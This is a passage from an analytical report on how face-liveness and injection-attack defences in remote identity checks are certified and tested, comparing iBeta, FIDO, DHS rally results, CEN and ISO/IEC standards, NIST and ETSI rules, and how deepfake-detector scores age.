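Evaluators try to reduce such differences with shared examples. Common Criteria (2010) provides guidelines and sample ratings for attacks on fingerprint systems, and ISO/IEC (2020), the second part of the 19989 series, has an annex with example calculations. Biometrics iTC, a technical community that writes Common Criteria tests for biometrics, suggests a rating for each test. Evaluators may depart from a suggested rating if the attack took more or less expertise or knowledge than expected, but they must report and justify the change. These measures should make laboratories more consistent, though they could also lead every laboratory to repeat the same mistake.

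Adding the points together is harder to defend. In the injection draft, replacing an expert with a layperson removes nine points, and each of the middle levels spans ten, so an attack that scored 38 would fall from Moderate to Enhanced Basic, while one that scored 39 would stay at Moderate. The factors also overlap. An expert usually needs less time than a beginner, so the same difficulty can be scored as expertise in one evaluation and as time in another. Tekampe and colleagues devote a section of their report to correlations between the factors.

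The main defence is practical. According to ISO/IEC, Common Criteria evaluators already accept comparable schemes for smartcards and similar devices. A common table of points also lets another laboratory follow an evaluator's reasoning and see which factor caused a disagreement. This justifies using the total to sort attacks roughly by difficulty, but an attack with 40 points doesn't necessarily take twice as much effort as one with 20. The method is still spreading. CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), a final draft of a European specification for testing face biometrics, includes a calculation of minimum attack potential.

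The injection draft notes that an attack's level can change over time, and FIDO expects to update its requirements as knowledge of attacks spreads. Attack potential is the minimum effort an attack takes, so a better tool can lower it, but a worse tool doesn't raise it because attackers can keep using the old one. When laboratories misjudge an attack because they haven't heard of a new tool, they therefore mostly rate it as harder than it is.

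Revising the standard corrects this only if it happens often enough. In August 2026, FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1, published in January 2025, as the active requirements. That version's revision history lists no change to the deepfake levels after August 2023, so the boundary between cheap, readily available deepfake tools and sophisticated ones was probably about three years old.

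## What a liveness certificate says and what open tests found

A liveness certificate has the same limits as the error rates behind it. It covers one version of the software, tested on particular dates with the vendor's chosen settings against a fixed list of attack species.

The FIDO Alliance spells out some of these limits. A vendor that offers its product at two thresholds has to submit both versions. Laboratories run separate tests for products that photograph the portrait on a document and products that read it from the document's chip, because the pictures differ in quality. If the product is only software running on a server, the vendor gives the laboratory a sealed copy and can't access it during the test. This stops the vendor from adjusting the software mid-test, but it also means the laboratory never attacks the live service that a bank's customers use.

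### iBeta's pass rule

ISO/IEC 30107 sets no pass mark, so iBeta chose its own. Paravision, a face recognition company that has passed iBeta's tests, says iBeta requires an APCER of 0% and a BPCER that can often be as high as 15%. A product therefore fails if it accepts one attack, but can still pass if it turns away one genuine user in ten. This gives vendors a reason to submit products with a very strict threshold, even if no bank would want to use it with real customers.

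The public learns little more from a certificate than that the product passed. iBeta lists vendors by the level they passed, and letters like Borgstrom's identify the device and software version. Vendors decide whether to publish their BPCER, and Paravision notes that many don't.

A list of passes also leaves out the failures, so a buyer who sees only the list won't know about them. A product that accepts 1% of attacks of one species and none of any other has about a 22% chance of getting through a test without accepting any. If the vendor could submit it three times, the chance of at least one pass would be about 53%.

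Vendors pay for the tests, which puts commercial pressure on laboratories. Paravision argues that this creates no conflict of interest because somebody has to pay, but that doesn't remove the pressure. iBeta's accreditation under NIST's laboratory programme gives an outside body some oversight of its work. The payment arrangement is a good reason to want published figures, but it isn't evidence that any particular result is wrong.

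### FIDO's public list

FIDO publishes more. In May 2026, FIDO Alliance's list of certified face verification products gave these details for products from two companies, iProov and Candour:

| | iProov Dynamic Liveness | Candour-Biometrics |
|---|---|---|
| Main software version | 9.0.3 | 1.4.0 |
| Laboratory | Ingenium Biometrics | TÜV Informationstechnik |
| Strangers accepted without any disguise | 0.021% | 0.00% |
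| Genuine users rejected | 0.14% | 4.40% |
| Attacks accepted (IAPAR) | 0.00% | 1.76% |
| Expiry date | 24 January 2028 | 24 January 2028 |

In these tests, Candour's product rejected about 30 times as many genuine users as iProov's. The comparison is rough because two laboratories ran the tests with different volunteers and may have chosen different attack species. Both certificates cover only products that photograph the document, so a bank that reads the document's chip would need a different certificate.

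The current requirements allow an IAPAR of up to 7% for any one species and up to 4% across all species combined. With 14 species and 150 attacks on each, a test contains 2,100 attacks. The 7% limit allows up to ten successes per species, or 140 in total, but the 4% limit caps the total at 84.

FIDO's list gives the overall rate but not the rate for each species. If Candour's test was as large as the current requirements specify, a rate of 1.76% means about 37 attacks succeeded. At least one species must then have succeeded three or more times, and the limit allows no more than ten successes per species. The rate for the worst species is therefore between 2% and 6.7%, a wide range for a bank that expects attackers to find that species.

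Candour's product would have failed under iBeta's rule, which allows no accepted attacks. But FIDO is stricter about how often a product rejects genuine users. It requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for that rate to be below 7%, while iBeta often allows 15%.

A Level 2 FIDO face certificate is no better evidence than a Level 1 certificate that a product stops masks. Both levels have the same limits on the share of attacks that succeed and use the same number of attack species. Level 2 differs in requiring more volunteers and a matcher that confuses strangers less often. FIDO's separate programme for the biometric components of login devices does vary the limit on successful attacks, from 15% at its lower levels to 7% at its higher ones. An early draft for that programme, from 2018, would have accepted up to 20% for most species and up to 50% for the worst.

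Biometric Update reported at the launch of the face programme that FIDO assesses accuracy across skin tones, ages and genders, but FIDO's requirements describe that evaluation as optional. The public entries for iProov and Candour give only one rate of each kind, with no demographic breakdown.

### When a certificate expires or needs a retest

Both products hold certificates under a FIDO Alliance (2024) policy that requires a new certification after three years and gives vendors six months' grace to complete it. iProov's certificate (FIDO Alliance, 2024) is dated 24 July 2024 and expires on 24 January 2028, three and a half years later, so the printed expiry date seems to include the grace period. Candour's certificate number contains the date 13 December 2024. Three years from then is December 2027, and the grace period would end in June 2028. Its listed expiry date matches neither and may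 be a clerical error.

A change to the product can require a retest sooner. If the hardware or sensor changes, the vendor must write an impact report, which the laboratory and FIDO use to decide what to test again. The vendor must also write one after a "significant" software update or when someone discovers a vulnerability. FIDO then decides whether the change is harmless, needs a limited recertification or needs a new certificate.

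This puts much of the responsibility on the vendor, who is the first to judge whether an update is significant. A bank might receive several small updates in three years without a retest. The policy is stricter about hardware, where any change that affects biometric performance requires a new certificate.

Better attacks don't automatically cancel a certificate. When FIDO publishes new requirements, it sets a date after which vendors can no longer certify against the old ones, but existing certificates remain in effect. FIDO states in its policy that this date doesn't mean the older products have become untrustworthy. A new attack could still trigger a review if somebody reports it as a vulnerability in a particular product.

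FIDO can suspend a certificate after giving the vendor at least 30 days' notice. It removes a suspended product from the public list but doesn't announce the suspension. Vendors may also keep a certification confidential. So a buyer who can't find a product on the list doesn't know whether it failed, lost its certificate or never went to a laboratory. FIDO now has a separate policy for face verification, so newer certificates may have different terms.

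### From stored images to people with phones

NIST ran the first large open comparison of passive liveness software in 2023. Ngan and colleagues used only publicly known attack types, so every developer could have built defences against them. Several developers' algorithms detected the familiar types well, but every algorithm made many errors on some of the others. NIST tested prototypes on stored images, so its results are now mainly useful as history. They showed that algorithms differed greatly and that publishing an attack didn't guarantee that developers could stop it.

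The 2024 Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), run by DHS, tested six active and 15 passive liveness systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system accepted 88% of attacks that used screens and printed pictures, while the median for those attacks was only 2%. A bank that didn't know which system it was buying would have had no way to rule out the one with the 88% rate.

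Active systems were harder for genuine users than passive ones. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, the best 94% and the worst 41%. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over. The median passive system made no errors on genuine users, although the worst accepted only 62%. Results also varied greatly by phone model, so a system that works well on one phone may reject many customers or miss more attacks on another.

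The demonstration had two other tracks. One tested how well 12 systems could distinguish 1,000 genuine US identity cards from 1,000 fakes. DHS didn't release the detailed results, but it advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST later adopted that figure in its guidelines. The other tested how well 16 systems could match selfies to the portraits on documents. Nine of them rejected the right person less than 1% of the time, while the worst failed to match anyone. More than half of the errors arose in extracting a usable face from the document, before any comparison with the selfie. Impostors who resembled their victims demographically succeeded ten times as often as random ones, without using a mask or fake image.

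### The 2025 rally

DHS followed the demonstration with its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025. For each measure, it set a minimum (the "threshold") and a stricter goal. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers the six active and 12 passive systems in the liveness track.

Only one of the 12 passive systems met the minimum for APCER, and only two others came close. Eight of the 12 met or beat the minimum for BPCER, so the typical passive system accepted enough real customers but also too many attackers. Three of the six active systems met or beat the minimum for APCER, but only two met the minimum for BPCER. One active system had the worst result on every measure.

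DHS gave each entry an alias, and vendors could choose to reveal theirs. Paravision identified itself as the passive system that met the APCER minimum. Idemia Public Security, a large identity technology company, had an active system that met every minimum. A third company, Identy, had an active system that accepted no attacks, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reported. It missed the 5% limit on BPCER by one percentage point. The last column below applies iBeta's rule to the same figures:

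| System | APCER | BPCER | DHS minimums for both rates | No accepted attacks, BPCER up to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy, active | 0% | 6% | Missed | Pass |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | Met | Fail |
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | Met | Fail |

iBeta would have used other attacks, and vendors might have chosen stricter thresholds for its test, so the last column doesn't predict what iBeta would find. It does show how much a verdict depends on the pass mark. The one system that missed a DHS minimum is the only one that passes under iBeta's rule.

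A bank can use these error rates to work out which system suits it, but it can't do this with a certificate that omits them. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 genuine applications and 1,000 attacks of the kinds DHS used. Identy's system would reject 6,000 genuine applicants and accept no attacks. Idemia's would reject 4,800 and accept 33 attacks, and Paravision's would reject fewer than 500 and accept 17. Choosing Identy over Paravision would stop 17 more attacks but turn away at least 5,500 more customers. On these figures alone, that would be worthwhile only if an accepted attack cost the bank more than about 320 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. If attacks were ten times as common, the ratio would fall to about 32.

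Speed is harder to compare because the figures for Identy (18 seconds) and Idemia (23 seconds) are average transaction times, while Paravision's 2.3 seconds is the software's run time. DHS measured user satisfaction only for active systems, and Identy had the highest score, at 96.3%. Paravision reports that DHS again found higher error rates among older users in some active systems.

The rally does not show whether liveness checks have improved since 2024. Four systems stopped every attack in the demonstration, and only Identy is known to have done so in the rally. But DHS changed the entrants and the scoring between the two, and may have changed the attacks. Idemia announced that its system caught every attack in the demonstration (Biometric Update, *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*), while its rally entry let through 3.3% of attacks. That could reflect harder attacks, a different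 product or a different threshold. To measure a trend, DHS would have to run some of the old attacks against the new systems and some of the new attacks against the old ones.

### Documents and matching in the rally

The document checks did much worse than the liveness checks. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes a test with genuine and counterfeit identity documents, smartphone images and independently measured error rates. Biometric Update reports that five of the seven systems missed the minimum for rejecting fraudulent documents, and four missed the minimum for accepting genuine ones.

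Microblink, the best performer, accepted 0.88% of the fraudulent documents and rejected 3.15% of the genuine ones. Incode rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fraudulent ones, above the 10% that NIST's guidelines allow. An anonymous system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was over three times as likely to accept a fraudulent document as a genuine one.

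Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) describes nearly half the systems as no better than chance. Microblink has a commercial interest in that description, but at least one of the published results supports it. Microblink mentions more than 2,000 test documents from 24 US states, while Biometric Update refers only to documents from Maryland and California. In the 2024 demonstration, performance depended on which state had issued the card, so this discrepancy affects how far a bank outside those two states can rely on the results.

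Matching was the strongest of the three tracks. Ten of 16 systems met all the minimums and five met all the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The word "spoof" in that title is misleading, because this track used ordinary images of other people rather than masks or fakes. The median system was 11 times as likely to match an impostor demographically similar to the victim as a random one, and only seven systems had acceptable error rates against similar impostors. The difference can still be small in absolute terms, since one vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or 0.02%. Three other vendors' systems failed to match the right person more than half the time, and one of the researchers thought configuration or image processing problems might be the cause.

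In September 2026 DHS announced an extension of its RIVR testing that will explicitly target deepfakes and identity documents made with AI, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). The 2025 results include no separate error rate for either, so they can't show how much a generator helps an attacker. The new tests could partly show this if DHS attacks the same systems with AI-made and conventional fakes and publishes separate rates for each kind of fake and each route into the system.

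### Whether the open tests discredit certificates

Vendors routinely advertise iBeta passes, but 11 of 12 passive systems missed the DHS minimum for attacks. To conclude that the certificates are weak, we would need to know which of those 11 held one, at what level, and whether DHS tested the certified version at the same threshold.

Most of this information is missing. Five companies have publicly claimed seven of the 18 liveness entries. The other 11 are anonymous, including the active system that came last on every measure. The system that accepted 88% of screen and print attacks in 2024 is also anonymous. An earlier version of it may have been certified, or no laboratory may ever have tested it.

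The companies that come forward are also mostly those with good results, and they choose which results to mention. Incode announced the second-lowest APCER among the passive systems, but its system missed the minimum, which only Paravision's passive system met. Aware said that its active system stopped all attacks in DHS classes A and B and that its passive system stopped all attacks in class C, as Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reported. Each claim covers only some of the classes, and the passive system missed the overall minimum.

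Aware is the closest to a test case because it also holds a FIDO certificate. Biometric Update reported in October 2025 that BixeLab had tested Aware's identity verification platform for the certification. If Aware entered the same software as its active system in the rally, the two results would be compatible, because FIDO's certification tests stop at its Level B and Aware reported no successful attacks in DHS's classes A and B. The comparison is loose, since FIDO's levels don't correspond to DHS's classes and FIDO measures IAPAR rather than APCER. If the certified software was instead the passive system, its failure to meet the DHS minimum would be more worrying, but FIDO's limits might still have allowed it to pass.

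The second comparison is Paravision, which reported an APCER and a BPCER of 0% in iBeta's Level 2 test but had an APCER of 1.7% in the rally. An attack species with a true success rate of 1.7% would produce no successes in 150 attacks about 8% of the time, so the gap could be luck. Differences in attacks, phones or software are more likely explanations, and none of them would make iBeta's result wrong.

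DHS could settle much of this by asking entrants which certificates they hold and publishing the laboratory, level and version beside each alias, without naming the company. If most of the systems that missed the minimum held current certificates for the same version and threshold, a certificate would be a poor predictor of performance against DHS's attacks, though it might still exclude even worse products. The data would be far better than guesswork, although eighteen entries are too few for a precise comparison and vendors who pay for certificates may build better products anyway.

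### A baseline and a buying guide

Paravision compares iBeta to Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies that electrical products are safe, and the DHS rally to *Consumer Reports*, which ranks them. Paravision won by the rally's criteria, so it has a reason to like the ranking, but the comparison is fair. A shopper can infer from a safety mark that a computer probably won't catch fire, but not whether it is faster than another.

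The case for the baseline is strongest for the weakest products. A system that accepts 88% of screen and print attacks would fail both iBeta's and FIDO's tests if the laboratory used similar attacks. A bank that insisted on a current certificate for the version it was buying would probably have avoided that system. Any vendor can also apply for certification at any time, whereas DHS tests systems only when it runs a rally and chooses among the companies that apply. A certificate also names the product, while the worst DHS results give only an alias, which is little help to a bank that may already be using the system.

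Published error rates are more useful for comparing products that would all pass the baseline. They show both kinds of error at one threshold, under the same attacks, so a bank can weigh the errors by what each would cost it instead of relying on the tester's pass mark. They also reveal differences that a perfect score hides. Paravision points out that its 0% on both measures at iBeta didn't help buyers compare it with other products that scored the same, or show its engineers what to fix.

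Rates can also mislead when vendors choose which ones to report. After the 2024 demonstration, ID R&D announced that its passive system had stopped every attack, as Biometric Update reported in *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. Paravision announced the lowest error when APCER and BPCER are combined, so both companies could claim to lead the same test. In the rally, Paravision's combined rate was below 2.2% and Identy's was 6%, but these combined rates don't show that Identy accepted fewer attacks.

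DHS doesn't intend its figures as approvals. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's own announcement, includes a notice that the result is not a DHS endorsement of the equipment. A rally result has no expiry date, and no rule requires the vendor to report later changes to the software. FIDO's certificate is better in this respect because it has an end date and a procedure for updates.

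A bank can require a current certificate for the version it will install, and also ask the vendor whether it entered the rally, under which alias, and with what version and threshold. Paravision recommends asking for the alias, and vendors with good results have little reason to refuse. A refusal is hard to interpret, because the vendor may have done badly or may be keeping its test results confidential.

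## Injection attacks and the limits of presentation testing

A liveness check can stop every photograph and mask that a laboratory holds up to a phone and still accept a video that bypasses the camera. Laboratories that test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 try only the first kind of attack, known as a presentation attack. Europe has had a standard for testing the second kind, known as an injection attack, since late 2024, and an international one should follow in 2027.

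### Where ISO/IEC 30107-3 stops

The first part of the ISO/IEC 30107 series identifies nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, but the series covers only Type 1 attacks, which happen at the capture device. Injection attacks are Type 2, because the attacker replaces the captured sample before the system extracts any features from it. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a preview of the European standard CEN/TS 18099, explains this distinction and adds that remote identity checks on phones and in browsers have created new opportunities for attacks that the series does not cover.

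The boundary suits systems whose operator owns the sensor. At a border gate, the agency controls the camera and the cable behind it, so a traveller's main opportunity to attack the system is in front of the lens. When someone opens a bank account as Ana, the camera and app are on the applicant's device, and the applicant may be the attacker.

A bank therefore cannot tell from a perfect score under Part 3 how often injected media would succeed. iBeta's test of the Iris ID device, for example, included no injected media, so it sets no upper bound on that rate.

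Liveness software may still catch some injected video. Temoshok and colleagues point out that forged media also has to pass the liveness check, which makes injection harder, but they don't consider this protection sufficient. A bank can't estimate this protection from an APCER, because a video shown on a tablet may have signs that an injected file lacks, such as glare or a visible edge. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reported in June 2024 that good liveness checks easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

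### Separating the media from the means of insertion

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024. The specification separates the false media used in an injection attack, the "injection attack instrument", from the means of inserting it, the "injection attack method". ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the CEN text. Like presentation testing, it sorts instruments into species by how the attacker made them, and it defines an attack type as one method combined with one species.

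The defences divide in the same way. Defences against the method are meant to confirm that the data came from a real camera and that nobody replaced it on the way. They check for an altered device or an imitation camera, or protect the data cryptographically. Defences against the instrument check the media itself for flaws left by editing or synthesis, or set a challenge that a video prepared in advance is unlikely to answer.

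A detector can catch injection attacks without examining the images. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise virtual cameras, which are programs that imitate a physical camera, from measurements of how the camera behaved. A more realistic fake face would not help an attacker get past such a detector. The researchers, who work for the identity company Verigram, used about 33,000 browser sessions, of which 2,812 were attacks. Given one random attack and one random genuine session, each model would rate the attack as more suspicious over 90% of the time. Some of that success may reflect differences between devices, because one platform supplied 77% of the genuine sessions but only 38% of the attacks. According to the paper, companies widely use this kind of detection, but researchers have published little about it.

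A generator could help an attacker pass random challenges. If an app randomly asks Ana to turn her head left then right, or right then left, a video prepared for one order will fit half the time. With 100 equally likely orders, it will fit 1% of the time. An attacker who generates the response live can avoid this limit. In April 2025, the ISO/IEC draft stated that live fakes usually have many defects that software can detect. This holds only as long as live generators remain noticeably worse than those that work in advance.

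### What an injection test measures

The tests have three levels. These are the minimums in the ISO/IEC draft, and CEN's own figures may differ:

| | Basic (Level 1) | Substantial (Level 2) | High (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species of false media | None | 10 | 15 |
| Methods of insertion | None | 2 | 3 |
| Work involved | Developer's own assessment, or 2–3 person-days at an evaluation centre | 25 person-days | At least 30 person-days |
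| Hardest attacks the product must resist | Basic | Moderate | High |

A Level 1 claim can therefore rest on the developer's own statement, with no attacks at all, unlike iBeta's Level 1 for presentation attacks.

At the higher levels, the draft calls for an error rate only for genuine users. The laboratory runs at least 300 genuine transactions and compares the share rejected with the developer's stated figure. The draft recommends a maximum rejection rate of 15%. It has no equivalent of the APCER for attacks, and the product fails if an attack within the level of the test works twice.

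In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, Andrew Hughes, who sits on the ISO committee and works for the liveness company FaceTec, attributes this to a difference between two professions. Biometric testers estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while IT security testers ask "did I get in or not?"

The security testers' question suits insertion, because a method that works on a particular device and app version will often keep working until somebody fixes the weakness. It suits the media less well, since a detector may accept one synthetic video and reject the next. Suppose one species, once inserted, succeeds in 10% of independent attempts. An evaluator who tries it five times has about an 8% chance of seeing the two successes needed to fail the product. With 20 attempts, the chance is 61%. The draft leaves the number of attacks to the evaluator's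 experience and lets the developer keep the report private, so a buyer may never learn how many attacks the laboratory tried.

### What the test leaves out

CEN/TS 18099 excludes presentation attacks and attacks at other points in the system. The ISO/IEC draft strongly recommends a separate test under Part 3 for products that include a matcher.

Both documents also exclude evaluating cryptographic mechanisms, such as secure elements, which are protected chips that can store keys. This is a significant gap because, according to the draft, defences against insertion usually depend on cryptography. An evaluator can try to bypass those defences, but the test doesn't establish that the developer implemented the cryptography correctly.

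CEN also excludes false media that the system rejects for poor quality. If an app turns away a blurred video before checking it for signs of attack, the rejection isn't evidence that the detector works. CEN's approach, unlike NIST's in 2023, is fairer for judging a detector but poorly suited to measuring uplift. A beginner whose videos always fail the quality check has committed no fraud. If a generator makes those videos sharp enough to pass, the beginner's chances improve, but researchers who excluded the earlier rejections will miss the change. The exclusion may not last, since a revised scope in the ISO/IEC draft omits it.

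Under the draft, a product can even pass without facing any false media, because evaluators who can't get an insertion method to work in the time available don't have to make any. The bank then knows that the product kept a skilled team out for a few weeks, but not whether it would recognise a deepfake if another team found a way in.

### From the 2024 text to the 2027 standard

Vendors and standards shops list CEN/TS 18099 with the dates 2024, 2025 and 2026, but these appear to be the same text. Slovenia's 2025 edition is identical to CEN's 2024 specification. The Slovak edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (ÚNMS SR, 2025), contains the 2024 text and is open for comments until November 2026. The Swedish edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (SIS, 2026), has the same scope and page count (37) as Slovenia's. A product tested against the "2026" edition therefore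 probably did not undergo a newer test. CEN approved the specification provisionally for three years, and after two years it asks its members whether to make the specification a full European Standard.

A joint group of biometrics and security specialists formally began work on ISO/IEC 25456 in March 2025, and Hughes expected it to take the usual three years. The project page for ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists the standard as a working draft, an early stage. It will probably still score attacks by their complexity, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

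Laboratories are already selling tests against the European text. iBeta began in June 2026 and offers tests up to Level 3, according to a sponsored article in Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). In the article, David Yambay, iBeta's assistant director, says that many details of the ISO/IEC standard are still under discussion and that he expects a more rigorous test. He recalls that Level 2 covers attacks of up to 39 points, as in the ISO/IEC draft, and that Level 3 covers attacks of up to 49, whereas the draft sets no upper limit for Level 3. Mayhew (2026) reported in September, in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, that the number of qualified laboratories is growing. Yambay attributes much of the vendors' interest to a European deadline.

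### What the rules require

The July 2025 NIST guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues treat presentation attacks, insertion attacks and forged media as separate problems. For presentation attacks, a service that collects biometrics remotely must keep its IAPAR below 7% in tests that follow Part 3. To counter insertion, it must use technical controls to increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media, and it must exchange data over an authenticated protected channel. NIST recommends, but does not require, that services authenticate the camera or device.

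The service must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. It must test its image-analysis software on available forgeries and genuine media, and record which kinds of forgery it tried and how often the software missed them. Organisations that rely on the service can ask for these results. But NIST sets no maximum miss rate, and specifies no standard test in its requirements on injection and forged media. The service must train staff who conduct checks by video to notice manipulated media, and have them make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face.

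Europe relies more on outside laboratories. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025) applies to trust service providers, which include the companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. If such a provider checks faces remotely, an accredited laboratory must test its injection defences under CEN/TS 18099 before the end of 2026. ETSI's Baseline identity proofing requires testing at the Substantial level, and its Extended identity proofing requires the High level. A laboratory must also evaluate the provider's PAD under ISO/IEC 19989-3 by the same deadline. Providers must have both evaluations repeated at least every two years and keep their defences up to date in between.

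ETSI sets no fixed APCER limit because it expects industry performance to improve quickly. Each provider sets its own goal, which must be at least as strict as industry best practice, and has to meet it in testing. This keeps the rules from containing a number that soon becomes outdated, but people can disagree about what best practice is.

Singal (2026) reported in October, in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, that the deadline also covers matcher performance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the ETSI specification the reference standard for checking people who receive qualified certificates, which have special status in EU law. The regulation applies from 19 August 2027, after the deadline, and leaves the specification's clauses on injection testing unchanged.

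The two sets of rules give buyers different evidence. Under NIST's rules, an agency can ask a supplier how often its software misses forged media, but the supplier may have chosen easy forgeries for the test. Under ETSI's rules, a laboratory chooses the attacks but gives a single verdict on insertion and forged media together. If CEN's metrics match those in the ISO/IEC draft, that verdict doesn't include an attack success rate.

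### How much of a success belongs to the generator

A generator can improve the false media, but the attacker still needs a way to insert it. A successful deepfake injection is therefore weak evidence of AI uplift by itself. The ISO/IEC draft notes that an unmodified sample of the victim sometimes fools a system. If an ordinary video of the victim would also have passed, the generator at most saved the attacker from having to find one.

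The chance of success has two parts:

chance of success = chance of inserting the media × chance that the system accepts it once inserted

Suppose that 10% of attackers can insert media by their own means and 50% can do so with outside help. The system accepts 20% of older fakes and 60% of those from a new generator. If the two parts are independent, the overall chances are:

| | Older fakes | New generator |
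|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own means of insertion | 2% | 6% |
| Outside help with insertion | 10% | 30% |

A study that compared only the 2% with the 30% would find a fifteenfold increase and might attribute all of it to AI. The generator accounts for a threefold increase, and help with insertion accounts for a fivefold one. The generator adds 4 percentage points for attackers without that help (from 2% to 6%) and 20 points for those who have it (from 10% to 30%).

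Researchers need results for all four combinations of media and insertion method. If they vary only the media, they can measure the generator's effect for one insertion method, but not how many attackers would manage to insert media that way. They can't measure the generator's effect at all if they vary only the insertion method.

Product evaluations aren't designed to provide these. At the draft's Substantial level, ten species and two methods make 20 combinations, but the draft requires only ten attack types. A laboratory could try every recording with one method and every synthetic video with the other. If only the synthetic videos succeeded, nobody could tell whether the media or the method was responsible. Yambay says iBeta is not concerned with which part of a system stops an attack, as long as something does. That is reasonable for a bank buying the whole system, but it doesn't help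 a researcher separate the causes.

ISO/IEC's proposed standard, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would set out how to test deepfake detection in biometric systems and report the results, partly so that results can be compared. It could fill part of this gap if it requires laboratories to report error rates for the media separately from how often insertion succeeds.

### Whether coding assistants blur the distinction

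Insertion is largely a software problem, so an AI system that writes and corrects code might help with that half of the attack too. The standards and laboratories provide no measurement of this. Temoshok and colleagues describe attackers using generative AI to create or alter media, and treat insertion as a separate step. In the sponsored article, Yambay says advancing technology may reduce the expertise an attack requires, and Borgstrom says the AI boom is greatly increasing the opportunities for attack. Neither mentions coding assistants or gives a figure.

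The ISO/IEC draft's points system could register such help but would not identify its source. An attack that needs experts in unrelated fields scores 13 points for expertise across discovery and exploitation, while an attack that needs one expert scores 9. The draft's example of unrelated fields is motion design and mobile security testing, which roughly matches the division between media and insertion. The score would fall by the same four points whether a generator replaced the motion designer or a coding assistant replaced the security tester. To tell the two apart, evaluators would have to rate the expertise for the media and for the insertion separately.

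## Why attack-success rates go out of date as generators improve

A laboratory can only test a product against attacks that exist on the day of the test. People use "degradation" for two different things that can happen when better generators appear later. The defence may get worse because newer attacks succeed against it more often, or the defence and its score may stay the same while fraudsters switch to attacks the score doesn't cover.

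Suppose a detector accepts 2% of older fakes and 20% of fakes from a new generator. If half of all attackers switch to the new generator, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 2% to 11%:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The bank is now less safe, but a laboratory that repeated its original test would still measure 2%. If the detector accepted only 2% of the new fakes, the bank would be as safe as before, but the old score would still be out of date because the test didn't include those fakes. An outdated score is a reason to run a new test, and the bank needs a better detector only if its protection has weakened.

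### Three premises and the replies to them

The argument against relying on an old rate has three premises:

1. Laboratories measure the rate on a sample of attacks.
2. New generators change which attacks fraudsters can make and which they use.
3. Detectors learn the traces of the attacks in their training data, so they may miss attacks that leave other traces.

An old attack-success rate doesn't set an upper limit on the present risk, because generators change and a bound calculated from one set of attacks doesn't cover attacks outside that set. The stronger claim that the present risk is probably higher than the old rate also depends on what detectors learn.

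Experiments give some support to three arguments a vendor could make for trusting an old score, but none of the arguments fully justifies it. The first is that some signs of an attack don't depend on the generator. A tablet screen, for example, reflects light in much the same way whatever video it plays. The second is that vendors also update their detectors. The third is that a more realistic face may not help an attacker if the app controls the capture.

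Because attackers can keep using old generators, a new one can't lower the success rate of the best available attack against an unchanged detector. The average success rate can still fall, for instance if many fraudsters adopt a convenient generator whose fakes are easy to detect.

### How detectors handle newer fakes

Researchers usually score deepfake detectors by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

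The best-known warning about old benchmarks is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), though its own fakes are now about two years old. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged in 2024 as possibly fake, drawn from 88 websites and covering 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the material by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Their earlier scores had been close to 1, so many were now little better than guessing.

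Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models, whose vendors had not seen the data, and these did better. The best scored 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video. Miyachi and Uys (2026) compare their own company's detector with these figures in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*.

Newer generators probably explain only part of the drop. People often submitted items they found hard to judge, so the collection was probably harder than a random sample of fakes from 2024. It also had more languages, settings and kinds of manipulation than the earlier benchmarks. Some audio labels required two commercial detectors to agree that a clip was fake, which favours commercial audio detectors.

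Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, made release dates part of the experiment. They arranged six datasets from 2018 to 2024 in order of release, trained small detectors on them as they appeared, and tested each detector on the datasets still to come:

score on future fakes = average AUC over all datasets released after the training date

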